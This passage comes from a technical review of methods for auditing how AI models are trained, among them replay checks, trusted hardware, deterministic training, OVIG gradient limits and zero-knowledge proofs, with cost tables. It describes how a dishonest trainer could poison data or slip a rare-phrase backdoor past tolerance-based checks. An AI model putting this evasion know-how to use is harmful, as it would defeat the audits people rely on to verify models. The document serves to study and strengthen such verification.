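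Jin and colleagues measured the costs for 2,048 training examples:

| Model | Layers × steps per block | Added training time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
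| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |

These runs used a simple optimiser. AdamW, a common choice for training language models, keeps two extra numbers for every weight. With AdamW, the added time for Llama-3.1-8B in the 4 × 8 setting rose from 21% to 33%, and checking a block took 83 seconds.

Bigger blocks reduce the overhead of recording a run, but there are fewer of them, so a trainer can confine its cheating to a smaller number. With 4 × 8 blocks, the Llama run has 128 blocks. If the trainer skipped half the steps, checking 5% of the blocks (about seven) would expose it 99.3% of the time. If it instead poisoned 10% of the data and concentrated the poisoned data in as few steps as possible, only two blocks would take in false data, and checking 20% of the blocks at random would find at least one of them only 36% of the time.

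A customer who suspects poisoning can improve the chance of detecting it by checking only the blocks where data enter the model. Jin and colleagues calculate a 97.8% chance of detection when the customer checks a number of these blocks equal to 10% of all blocks in the run. The chance is this high because data enter the model in only 16 blocks, and the customer checks about 13 of them.

Checking is also slow compared with training. Seven blocks take more than five minutes of TEE time to check, while the recorded run took 76 seconds. The TEE uses a CPU, which is cheaper than a GPU, and several TEEs can work in parallel.

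Jin and colleagues advise customers to choose blocks only after training ends. If customers start earlier, the trainer may notice how often the TEE is busy and adjust its cheating. Waiting is easy for a job that lasts a few minutes, but for a two-month run the trainer would have to keep the records until the end.

Those records would be enormous for a frontier run. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. If each token produces 16,000 two-byte numbers at a boundary between groups of layers, storing the results that cross one boundary would take about 500 petabytes, and storing the gradients would take as much again. A trainer could keep just the hashes and recalculate the values on demand, but the recalculated values would have to match the originals bit for bit. Jin and colleagues propose AFTUNE only for fine-tuning and for running finished models.

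### Who does the replay

In the simplest arrangement, the auditor repeats the chosen stretches on its own computers, using the trainer's data, weights and code for those stretches. Shavit (2023), who proposes a wider scheme for monitoring AI chips in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, expects that trainers would refuse to reveal these. Chang and colleagues point out that privacy rules may also forbid a trainer to upload sensitive data, even to an honest auditor.

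In one special case, the auditor already has the data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public data trust that would license training data to developers and check that they used nothing else. Replaying a run would reveal no new data to the trust, but the developer would still have to show it the weights and code.

Chang and colleagues suggest a replay that uses no real data. The auditor takes two neighbouring checkpoints and constructs artificial examples that would take the model from the first to the second. If the checkpoints come from genuine training, those examples should resemble the kind of data the model was meant for, and a new model trained on them should do well on a test. This can help tell a real record from a forged one, but it can't show which documents the trainer used, and the auditor still sees the weights and the training method.

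If the trainer replays the stretches on its own computers, the auditor sees none of the trainer's secrets but has to trust whatever protects the replay, such as the obfuscated program in Training Witnesses.

Frontier developers therefore need to run the replay somewhere else, either in a TEE or on a cluster that both sides trust. A TEE would release only a signed verdict and the hashes of the code and data. Unlike the training cluster, it could be kept outside the trainer's data centre so that the trainer can't tamper with it. But an auditor who had the machine might use the same kind of physical attack to read the weights.

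In a jointly trusted cluster, both parties would inspect the machines and the replay software beforehand and guard the building together. The trainer would bring in the records, and the computers would have no outside connection. After the replay, the two sides would release an agreed result, such as "all 100 stretches passed", and wipe or destroy the disks. The auditor would have to trust that the trainer hadn't tampered with the machines, and the trainer that nobody had hidden a copy or a transmitter. If the cluster also used TEEs, a cheat would have to get past both the guards and the chips.

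The cluster could be fairly small. Replaying 1% of the Llama run within the same 67 days takes about 164 of the same chips, compared with 16,384 for the training. Guarding 164 chips for two months is much easier than guarding the full training cluster, and technicians from both sides could watch every repair.

Even then, the auditor would learn more than the verdict. It could estimate the size of the model from the memory and time a replay takes, and the amount of data used in each step from the size of the records. A developer that considers these figures secret could pad its records and slow down the replay, though this would take somewhat more storage and time.

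## Separating rounding differences from cheating

Replay works only if the auditor can tell a false record from an honest one. This is hard because two honest runs with the same code, data and seeds rarely end with identical weights. Computers round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions.

### Why two honest runs differ

Single precision, a common 32-bit number format, keeps about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, the numbers it can store are 8 apart. Suppose a chip has to add 100,000,000, 3 and 3.

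- If it starts with the large number, 100,000,003 rounds back to 100,000,000. The same happens with the second 3, so the result is 100,000,000.
- If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 6, and 100,000,006 rounds to 100,000,008.

Both results are slightly wrong, and neither chip has malfunctioned.

A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors and combines their partial results. In the fastest software, each processor adds its part as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition varies from run to run. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the most troublesome case, the backward pass of attention. Attention lets each token in a language model draw on other tokens, and the backward pass computes its gradients. When they ran the same backward pass ten times, the largest deviation in any gradient value averaged 0.00024 or 0.00049, depending on the type of attention. Most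 other operations already add in a fixed order or can do so with little loss of speed.

The order of addition can also vary when GPUs combine their gradients. Changing the chip model changes the order too, because a chip with more or larger processors divides the same sum differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found that training gave different results on each of three types of NVIDIA GPU, even with the same software version and seed and with the software's deterministic settings switched on.

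Finally, chips sometimes produce a wrong number without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one such fault per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run of ten million GPU-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000 of them.

### How much room a tolerance leaves

An auditor who insists on identical weights will reject honest trainers. If the auditor allows small differences, a dishonest trainer can use this allowance to steer the model. The allowance also has to grow with the length of the replayed stretch, because each step starts from the slightly different weights the previous step produced.

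*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a cheat can do within such an allowance. The attacker picks questions that the model only just answers correctly. At each step, it adds a small multiple of a second gradient to the honest one, making the multiple as large as the check permits. This second gradient pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when the auditor measured the distance between the replayed and recorded weights, as in Proof-of-Learning.

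| Steps per replayed stretch | Qwen3-4B (language) | BERT-large (text classification) | ResNet-152 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

Su and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they tested only the distance check in Proof-of-Learning. Still, the trend is a problem for a trainer that saves a checkpoint only every thousand steps. Ordinary tests of the finished model wouldn't help much either. In a separate experiment, the attacker changed all ten targeted answers in both Qwen3-4B and ResNet-152, while each model's overall accuracy moved by less than 0.1 percentage points.

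### Making training repeatable to the last bit

The first remedy is bitwise determinism: fixing the order of every addition so that an honest rerun gives exactly the same weights. The auditor can then compare hashes of the weights, with no allowance for rounding differences. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also need determinism for their zero-knowledge proofs, which check the individual operations that the GPU performed.

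Researchers trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100 GPUs in one machine, using deterministic versions of attention, matrix multiplication and communication. Each step took 1.6% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192. Slowdowns in that range would add about $0.8 million to $4.3 million to the cost of a $53 million run.

Attention accounted for most of the extra time, except with the shortest texts. Its backward pass on its own took 23–82% longer, with the largest slowdowns on long texts. Matrix multiplication added about 0.8% to the step time, and communication added almost nothing.

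The backward pass is slow because processors have to wait for one another. To keep the order of additions fixed, processor 2 must wait until processor 1 has added its part to a given piece of the gradient, processor 3 must wait for processor 2, and so on. If all the processors start with the same piece, most of them stand idle. Qiang and colleagues stagger the processors so that they start with different pieces. With four processors and four pieces, processor 1 works through the pieces in the order A, B, C, D, processor 2 in the order B, C, D, A, and so on. At any moment each processor is adding to a different piece, so none has to wait. The order of additions to each piece is still fixed.

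In most language models a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so some processors have far more work than others. DASH balances the work by pairing the longest tasks with the shortest. A simpler variant processes the pieces in reverse order.

On NVIDIA H800 GPUs, DASH made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. The standard deterministic version has up to 37.9% lower throughput than the nondeterministic one, so the pass can take 61% longer. Even if the best improvement applied to that worst case, the pass would still take about a quarter longer than without determinism. DASH saved between 2% and 10% of the time for the forward and backward passes over a whole block of a language model. The schedule that was best in theory was sometimes slower than others in practice, because it needed more of the processors' fastest memory than was available and, in one test with very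 long texts, because signals between distant processors took too long.

Qiang and colleagues, two of whom work at ByteDance, report that an average gain of about 5% matches their own experience of training on thousands of GPUs. They also say deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry, because it is hard to find the cause of a failed run without reproducing it. An audit adds little overhead for a developer that already trains this way.

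#### Communication inside a machine

The eight-GPU measurement leaves out tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across GPUs that must then add up their partial results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that NVIDIA's fast method for this addition stops being deterministic for messages above 128 megabytes. The two deterministic alternatives reduced bandwidth by 64% and 89%.

They estimate that the better of the two could make each step take 6–10% longer. Elsewhere in the paper they expect the effect to be small, because the GPUs can compute while they communicate, but their example is a 100-megabyte message, which is too small for the problem to appear. They propose new communication software with a fixed order for eight GPUs, which nobody has yet built and tested for this purpose. Surprisingly, communication between machines was deterministic by default at every size they tried in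 a test with two machines.

#### Different chips and faulty chips

All of this makes a run repeatable on the same type of chip. An auditor with other chips would need software that adds numbers in the same order on every chip, which would probably be slower because it couldn't adapt to each chip's layout. Manufacturers also differ in details that affect whether results are identical, such as how a chip handles extremely small numbers.

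*Verde* (2025) uses the RepOps library to make training deterministic. Several trainers do the same job, and a referee settles any disagreement. The result is sound as long as at least one trainer is honest, so the scheme can fail if they all collude or, for example, all rent from the same faulty data centre. This could suit a customer who buys training from strangers, but a frontier developer would have to give its data and method to a competitor and pay for the run twice.

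Determinism also does not prevent silent faults. Suppose 100 faults occur at random in a run of a million steps, each changes the recorded weights, and the auditor replays 1% of the steps. The chance of hitting at least one fault is about 63%, the same as if the trainer had falsified 100 steps, so an honest trainer would fail a strict audit more often than not.

If the auditor excuses isolated mismatches, a trainer could slip a few hundred malicious documents into one step and blame the mismatch on the hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this among their open problems. They suggest statistical tests, since real faults should be random or follow known patterns, such as a failing row of memory. Those patterns would first have to be measured on current chips. Records of intermediate results might also help, because a fault starts in a single calculation, whereas an undeclared batch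 changes the model's input and so affects everything after it.

### Recording how the trainer rounded

The second family of remedies assumes that the trainer's and the auditor's chips will produce different results. In Srivastava and colleagues' method, both sides calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each operation, such as a layer's matrix multiplication. Rounding errors first appear in the last few digits, so this usually removes the difference.

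Rounding fails to make two results match when they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. Srivastava and colleagues give an example in which a chip adds 10.02, 13.162813 and 0.2 in 32 bits and then rounds the sum to 16. Adding the numbers in one order gives about 23.382814, and in another about 23.382813. The halfway point between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers is 23.3828125, so the first result rounds up to 23.390625 and the second down to 23.375. Rounding makes the difference about 8,000 times larger.

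The trainer therefore keeps a log of its rounding decisions, which the auditor copies. For example, if both are rounding to whole numbers and the trainer gets 7.501 while the auditor gets 7.499, the trainer logs "up" and the auditor also rounds up to 8. But copying every decision would cause new errors. If the trainer got 7.001 and rounded down to 7, an auditor who got 6.999 and copied that decision would get 6, whereas ordinary rounding would give 7. So the trainer logs decisions only for results that are far enough from the number they round to, and the auditor rounds the rest in the ordinary way.

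With these logs, Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on all three types of GPU for ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Exact agreement also makes disputes easy to settle. The two sides compare hashes halfway through the run, then halfway through whichever half contains the first mismatch, and so on. In a run of a million steps, they find the first step where they differ after about 20 comparisons.

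A dishonest trainer could put false entries in the log to nudge the results. The auditor can prevent most of this by following an entry only when its own result is close to the boundary. Speed is a bigger obstacle for large models, because developers usually train them with 16-bit numbers and AI chips are many times slower at 64-bit arithmetic.

### Setting a limit from honest runs

OVIG needs neither determinism nor logs. Su and colleagues designed it for customers who pay an outside company to fine-tune a model, and it works as follows:

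1. Before the job starts, someone trains honestly for a few stretches and repeats them on several types of GPU. At the end of each stretch, they compute gradients from the original and the repeated weights, on the same batch of data, and note how much each value differs.
2. They turn the largest differences into a boundary, which is a list of limits for 23 percentiles. There is one limit for the median difference, for example, and another for the very largest. They multiply all the limits by three for safety and publish them.
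3. The trainer does the job and commits to its checkpoints.
4. Auditors replay some randomly chosen stretches. For each one they compute the gradient from their own final weights and from the trainer's. The stretch passes only if the differences stay within the limit at every percentile, in both absolute and relative terms.

Checking many percentiles makes it harder to hide a large change in a few values, which a single overall distance can average away.

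Su and colleagues tested OVIG on Qwen3-4B, BERT-large, ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. They set the limits using ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. Even before they tripled the limits, honest steps failed at most 0.433% of the time. Every instance of four simple cheats failed: skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating with less precision than promised, and altering the input data. With Qwen3-4B, changing a single token produced differences that were typically about 700 times the limit. Training on undeclared documents should therefore be obvious in any stretch the auditors replay.

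False alarms are still a concern, because one failed stretch fails the whole job. In the worst case, a boundary set on one dataset and used on another rejected 1.1% of honest stretches, even with the tripled limits. At that rate, an honest trainer would fail about 24% of audits that check 25 stretches. The auditor would need to set a new boundary for each dataset, or replay a failed stretch on other hardware before accusing anyone.

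OVIG's estimated overhead is moderate. Su and colleagues considered a million-step job that trains 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, with a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and five auditors replaying 5% of the stretches. The audit would add 14.3% to the computing, and the trainer would store about 46 gigabytes of evidence, compared with 91 terabytes if it saved every step. They estimated that rounding logs would require 4.75 times as much extra computing and over 1,100 times as much storage. This comparison favours OVIG because the logs have to cover the whole model even when the job trains only a small part of it.

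At that rate, auditors would catch cheating confined to one stretch only 5% of the time. To compensate, OVIG requires a deposit, about $493 in this example, which the trainer loses if it fails the audit. But the deposit has to be roughly 20 times what the trainer could gain by cheating, so a frontier developer that could gain $50 million would have to deposit about $1 billion.

### A trainer who knows the boundary

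The boundary is public, so a dishonest trainer can design an attack that stays within it. Su and colleagues tested such an attack on nearly undecided answers, again making the second gradient as large as the check allowed. In 100 steps without any check, the attack changed 86% of the chosen answers in Qwen3-4B and all of them in BERT-large and ResNet-152. Under OVIG it changed none, even when the auditors replayed 2,000 steps at a time. Su and colleagues didn't run this attack on Stable Diffusion.

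For comparison, they also replaced the boundary with a simplified version of Choi and colleagues' memorisation test. The attack still succeeded 86% of the time, so the test offered no protection here.

This is good evidence that one attack doesn't work over a short period. Over 100 steps on Qwen3-4B, the permitted push typically covered about 1/70,000 of the distance needed to change an answer. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of steps, a million steps would cover about a seventh of that distance. This rough extrapolation suggests that small pushes could matter in a long training run, especially if the trainer has a better attack.

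A better attack may well exist, because OVIG checks gradients and not the weights themselves. If a trainer secretly changes the weights W by an amount δ, the gradient g changes by

g(W + δ) − g(W) = H̄δ,

where the matrix H̄ describes how strongly the gradient on the test batch reacts to each change in the weights, averaged between W and W + δ. Su and colleagues use this formula to argue for gradients, since it gives more weight to changes that matter for the training objective. But it also means that a large δ can pass if H̄δ is close to zero. A backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase might have this property, because the phrase is unlikely to appear in the test batch. The rules of the job also fix that batch in advance, so the trainer can design δ around it. Auditors could make this harder by drawing the batch at random after the trainer has committed to its checkpoints, and by checking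 the distance between the weights as well. Nobody seems to have tested either the attack or these defences.

Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimiser's memory, which is a serious gap for large language models because AdamW and similar optimisers depend on that memory. They also leave confidentiality to future work, so the auditors see the data.

OVIG also needs someone honest to set the boundary. A customer who hires a trainer has good reason to set it tightly, but a developer under audit would prefer a loose one, and could get it by choosing software with unusually erratic rounding for the test runs. The auditor could insist on setting the boundary on a cluster both sides trust. But if that cluster uses the same type of chip as the developer's, the auditor can ask for bitwise determinism instead, which leaves no rounding allowance to exploit.

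## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replay works only if both sides trust the party or chip that redoes the calculations. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for this trust. The trainer does extra computation on its own computers and sends the auditor a short file, which the auditor can check in under a second. The drawback is that a complete proof of a large training run requires an enormous amount of extra computation.

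### From a training step to equations

A proof system checks equations made of additions and multiplications over a finite field, here the whole numbers modulo a large prime p. To prove a training step, the trainer must turn it into a long list of such equations, called constraints.

Weights and gradients are mostly fractions, so the trainer first scales them up to integers. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) multiplies every number by 2^16, or 65,536. The weight 0.75 becomes 49,152 and the input 0.5 becomes 32,768. Their product, 1,610,612,736, is too large by a factor of 65,536, so the trainer divides by that factor and rounds to get 24,576, which stands for 0.375. The multiplication takes a single constraint, but the rounding takes more because the trainer must also show that the discarded remainder was small enough.

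Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, which is surprisingly cheap to check. Suppose the trainer claims that C = AB, where

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50].

Once the trainer has fixed C, the auditor picks a random vector r, say (2, 3), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Here both are (104, 236). If the trainer had written 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (104, 239) and the check would fail. This check, called Freivalds' algorithm, takes about 3n² multiplications for large n × n matrices, compared with n³ for redoing the product, and a false C passes with probability at most 1/p. Sun and colleagues use a related method, the sumcheck protocol, which works even when the auditor has only commitments to the matrices.

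Other operations have no formula made of additions and multiplications. ReLU, a function between the layers of many networks, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For each input Z, Sun and colleagues' method makes the trainer commit to its absolute value Z′ and to a sign S, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The trainer then proves that

Z = Z′(2S − 1), A = Z′S, G_Z = G_A·S,

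where A is the output, G_A is the gradient arriving from the next layer and G_Z is the gradient that ReLU passes back. For Z = −3, Z′ is 3 and S is 0, so the output and the gradient are both zero. The trainer must also prove that Z′ isn't negative. Otherwise it could enter Z′ = −3 and S = 1, which satisfy the first equation and give an output of −3.

Softmax, which attention uses to turn a list of scores into proportions, is harder because it involves exponentials and a division. A common solution is a public table of inputs and outputs, with a proof that each pair the trainer used appears in it. The number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 512 tokens in a model with 32 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) produces 8.4 million scores in every layer. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) timed the parts of such a proof for the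 forward pass alone, in models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that softmax took 56–64% of the total.

The backward pass adds two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass, because the trainer needs a gradient for each layer's inputs and another for its weights. An optimiser such as AdamW then adds a square root and a division for every weight it updates.

All these equations describe fixed-point arithmetic, while GPUs train in floating point and round differently. The trainer could use fixed point from the start, or the auditor could accept small differences. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg et al., 2025) allows a set tolerance for every number. This tolerance brings back a weakness of replay, because a dishonest trainer can try to steer the model within it.

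### One proof for many steps

A run of a million steps would produce a million proofs, so the trainer combines them in pairs. Checking a proof is a short calculation, so the trainer can run a program that checks two neighbouring proofs and prove that it accepted both. The new proof replaces the pair and is about as long as either of them. Each proof includes a hash of the weights before and after its step, and the program also checks that one step ends with the weights the next begins with. Twenty rounds of pairing reduce a million proofs to one.

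Akgül and colleagues report final proofs of about 4–6 megabytes that take less than 0.2 seconds to check. Folding saves the auditor a lot of work, but the trainer still has to make a proof for every step.

Sun and colleagues reduce the trainer's work by stacking similar operations from different layers and steps and proving the whole stack at once. For a network with 10 million parameters, one A100 GPU took 49 seconds to prove a training step in the original order of the calculation. Stacking the layers within a step reduced this to 6.2 seconds, and stacking 16 steps reduced it to 0.84 seconds per step. Longer stacks made the proofs smaller but no faster to produce, because the GPU ran out of memory. The trainer also has to keep the checkpoints for all the steps in a stack.

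### What researchers have proved so far

The first practical proofs of training, from 2023, covered logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Liang and colleagues reran the software for these proofs on a model with about 1,000 parameters. Producing the proof took ten minutes, and committing to the weights took another hour.

Kaizen (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) proves complete training steps for deep networks, including the backward pass. According to Liang and colleagues, it took 882 seconds to prove each step for VGG-11, an image network with 10.1 million parameters. Sun and colleagues' zkDL was about 1,000 times faster on a much simpler network with nearly the same number of parameters. VGG-11 does far more arithmetic per parameter because it applies the same weights at many positions in an image. zkDL also leaves more work for the auditor. Even with 1,024 steps in a stack, checking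 takes 0.19 seconds per step, or more than two days for a million steps.

VeriLoRA (2026) applied zero-knowledge proofs to language models, proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning on OPT-13B, which has 13 billion parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the proving time at about 250 seconds on an A100. At that speed, one GPU would need nearly three days to prove a job of 1,000 steps. Because LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, the proof can skip the weight gradients and optimiser updates for the original model, but the calculation still has to run forward and backward through all its layers.

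Akgül and colleagues also prove LoRA steps and tie each one to a committed dataset. Each entry in the dataset's Merkle tree includes the example's source, its licence and a hash of the steps used to prepare it. The trainer can publish the seed that selects the examples, so the auditor knows which entries went into each batch. If the selection must stay secret, the trainer can prove that every example belongs to the tree without revealing which entry it is. The proof can also enforce quotas, such as a maximum number of examples per language in each pass through the data.

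In their abstract, Akgül and colleagues report a proving time of 16.8–31.2 seconds per step for texts of 2,048 tokens. The approximations made the model somewhat worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity by 2–3%. The abstract doesn't give the size of the base model, so it is hard to tell from these times whether the method is faster than VeriLoRA. The results need independent confirmation, and the paper's review of earlier work includes long digressions on Wi-Fi sensing and keystroke eavesdropping.

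Liang and colleagues' method, from October 2026, reaches 13 billion parameters by proving a model's test score, which is much easier than proving how the model was trained. The auditor chooses how to score the model, the trainer commits to its weights, and the auditor then reveals the test texts. The trainer proves the score that the committed model achieved on them. This is a private evaluation without a TEE. It can show that a model predicts medical text well, for example, but not how the trainer achieved that.

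The 131 seconds for 13 billion parameters is also an estimate, not a measurement of a complete proof. Liang and colleagues timed individual operations on synthetic numbers, interpolated some of the timings, and added them up. Committing to the weights of a model that size would take about another half hour, though the trainer has to do it only once.

| System | Model | What the trainer proves | Proving time |
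|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (2023) | Simple network, 10 million parameters | A full training step | 0.84 s per step |
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11, 10.1 million | A full training step | 882 s per step |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | OPT-13B, 13 billion | One LoRA step | About 250 s |
| Akgül and colleagues (2025) | Language model with LoRA | A LoRA step on committed data | 16.8–31.2 s per step |
| Liang and colleagues (2026) | 13 billion | A score on the auditor's texts | 131 s (estimated) |

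None of this work scales to a frontier run. A zkDL training step with a batch of 64 images takes about 4 × 10^9 FLOP, which an A100 running at half its top 16-bit speed would finish in about 25 microseconds. The proof took 0.84 seconds, roughly 30,000 times as long. At that ratio, proving a 67-day run like the Llama example would take the same number of chips more than 5,000 years.

### Proving a random sample of a frontier run

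Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to avoid this cost by proving only a small random sample of the run, and by making the rest of the record impossible to change later. Their design goes as follows:

1. Before the run, the trainer commits to its dataset, its starting weights and a private specification of one training step. The specification lists every operation, the order of the additions, the optimiser, and how a seed selects each batch.
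2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one step on them and proves that the result follows from its commitments.
3. During the run, the trainer's GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, such as the layer's input and output. The trainer publishes these hashes in a chain.
4. A separate device on the cables between the servers hashes the traffic.
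5. The auditor commits to a secret seed before the run and reveals it once the trainer's record is final. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the auditor will check.
6. The trainer repeats the selected calculations on its GPUs. It then proves that the inputs and outputs match the published hashes, and that the arithmetic is correct to the last bit.
7. Each proof also updates a running total of FLOP. No valid proof exists once the total exceeds a bound that the trainer published at the start.

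Unlike attestation, the private specification does not require anyone to read the trainer's secret code. The program that checks the trainer's values is public and accepts only a fixed set of operations, such as matrix multiplication and attention, so the trainer has no obvious place in the specification to hide a collection of books or an instruction to fetch more data. The checking program runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program and produces a proof that it ran correctly.

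#### The witness on the cables

The recording device is meant to stop the trainer from inventing hashes for a run that never took place. Any number that one server sends to another must appear in both the trainer's record and the device's. Ideally, the auditor would own the device. A network card with signed software would be easier to install, but the auditor would have to trust the card's maker, as with a TEE.

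Two engineering problems remain. The device has to hash at least 400 gigabits per second, and nobody has yet built the open, formally verified version that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want. NVIDIA's communication software also has no stable public format for the bytes it sends, so an auditor can't yet reliably match those bytes to particular weights or gradients.

The design uses two hash functions because neither is efficient in both hardware and proofs. Chips compute SHA-256 quickly, but each use inside a proof takes about 7,500 constraints. Poseidon, which was designed for proofs, takes about 75 but is slow in ordinary hardware. The recording device therefore uses SHA-256, and the trainer's GPUs use Poseidon.

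#### What the trainer has to keep

The trainer needs the old weights to answer a challenge. Keeping the weights from the last 100 steps of Llama 3.1 405B would take 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large data centre. If the auditor samples steps only at the end of training, the trainer must keep the weights from every step or be able to recreate any step exactly from checkpoints.

The run could instead be split into many short windows, each with its own secret seed. The trainer would complete the proofs for each window before deleting that window's weights. If the trainer can't produce a selected value, the auditor has to treat this as a failed check. If the auditor drew a replacement instead, the trainer could delete the incriminating parts of the record.

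### Checking floating-point numbers

The proposal's main technical novelty is to prove the floating-point calculation the GPU performed. It splits each number into a sign, an exponent and its digits, all integers, and uses further constraints to describe how the chip rounds. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running sum takes about 90 constraints.

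Freivalds' algorithm no longer works, because A(Br) and Cr involve different additions and so round differently even when C is right. The auditor has to check individual entries of C instead. In a typical matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B, each entry is the sum of 16,384 products, so checking one takes about 1.5 million constraints. C has 33.6 million entries, and the proposal checks 4,605 of them.

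If a trainer falsifies a fraction f of the entries, the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − f)^4,605. If 1% are false, the chance of missing them all is about 10^−20. If 0.1% are false, the auditor still finds at least one 99% of the time. If 0.01% are false, or about 3,400 entries, the chance of finding one falls to 37%. Nobody has established how much harm a trainer could do by falsifying so few, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this as an open problem.

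A trainer can add undeclared text without falsifying any matrix multiplication. Every later calculation is correct for the text the model received, so only checking the input against the committed dataset would expose the addition.

The auditor can also catch a false step only by selecting it. If 1% of all steps are false, fully checking 1,000 random steps would miss all the false ones in about one audit in 23,000. But if only one step in a million is false, a sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call the scheme "detection-grade".

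### Why the estimated cost is so low

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their design to add 2–10% to the cost of training. They contrast this with a 2025 estimate by Baker and co-authors that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost by about 5 × 10^5. Given the ratio of 30,000 for zkDL, such an estimate seems plausible for proving every operation.

The 2–10% overhead comes from making the run repeatable to the last bit, hashing the intermediate values and storing the weights, which together produce a record that an auditor could challenge. The proofs add their own overhead, which stays low only because they cover so little of the run.

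Each proof takes far more computing than the training it checks. The estimate is for a piece of training with 2,048 tokens, which one chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second would complete in about 12 seconds. The sampled proof would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours, around two million times as much computing. A proof of every multiplication would take about 18 billion times as much, because floating-point constraints require a lot of computing and Freivalds' shortcut is unavailable.

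These figures assume that a GPU can prove a million constraints per second, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues haven't measured and say may be optimistic. They also give inconsistent estimates of how much sampling saves, both 82,000 and about 100,000, while their totals imply about 210,000. Multiplying out the model's dimensions gives only about 8,500. This error affects the comparison with a complete proof, but not the estimate for the sampled one.

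They illustrate the total with a mix of checks on a run of 100,000 steps that costs $100 million:

| Type of check | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $12 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 500 | $60 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row | 100 | $360 | $36,000 |
| All layers, forwards and backwards | 10 | $14,000 | $140,000 |

The total of $326,000 is about 0.3% of the training budget, but this cheaper mix of checks would not achieve the detection rate given above for 1,000 full checks. Those would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the budget. If 1% of the steps were false, the ten full checks in the mix would have only a 10% chance of including a false one. The narrower checks would include many more false steps, but each examines only a small part of a step.

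A "full" check may cover only part of a training step. With the 16 million tokens per batch assumed for the Llama example, a step contains about 7,800 pieces of 2,048 tokens. If the auditor checked only one piece, the trainer could hide undeclared text in the others. Checking the gradients summed over the whole batch would make the proof take roughly 200 times as much work.

#### How far the proposal is from a working system

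Most of the 2–10% overhead comes from bitwise determinism, and that figure is taken from the team's eight-GPU test. The hashing overhead, 0.5–1.5%, is an estimate for software not yet optimised. The total leaves out the slowdown from tensor parallelism.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, or mid-2029. They allow six to ten years for special-purpose chips. Meeting the 36-month estimate would require specialists in cryptography, hardware and machine learning to make progress on 13 open problems at the same time.

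They consider one of these problems the riskiest, but describe it confusingly. In one passage they write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the backward pass) for a model with a million parameters or more. Taken literally, this is wrong. zkDL and Kaizen did it for about 10 million parameters, and VeriLoRA proved a backward pass through a model with 13 billion.

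Nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a whole language model in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. The earlier systems used fixed-point numbers, and VeriLoRA updated only a small set of added weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set the goal of proving the gradients of a transformer (the standard design for language models) with at least a million parameters, with every bit matching the GPU's result. They say the protocol will need a redesign if this turns out to be impossible.

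### The running FLOP total

The FLOP counter is the part of the proposal closest to existing law. Suppose the trainer publishes a bound of 10^25 FLOP, and its private specification implies 8 × 10^18 FLOP per step. Each proof adds this amount to the previous total and shows that the result doesn't exceed the bound. After 1,250,000 steps the total is exactly 10^25, and the trainer can't produce a valid proof for another step.

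A running total of compute needs a proof for every step, but the proposal covers only a sample of steps. This may not matter much when every step uses the same amount of compute, since the auditor can multiply the number of steps by the compute used in one.

The total is accurate only if the trainer ran what it specified, but large lies are fairly easy to catch:

- If the model has wider layers than the trainer declared, its weights won't fit the committed Merkle tree.
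- If it has more layers, the gradients won't match the specification, and the recording device will see too much traffic.
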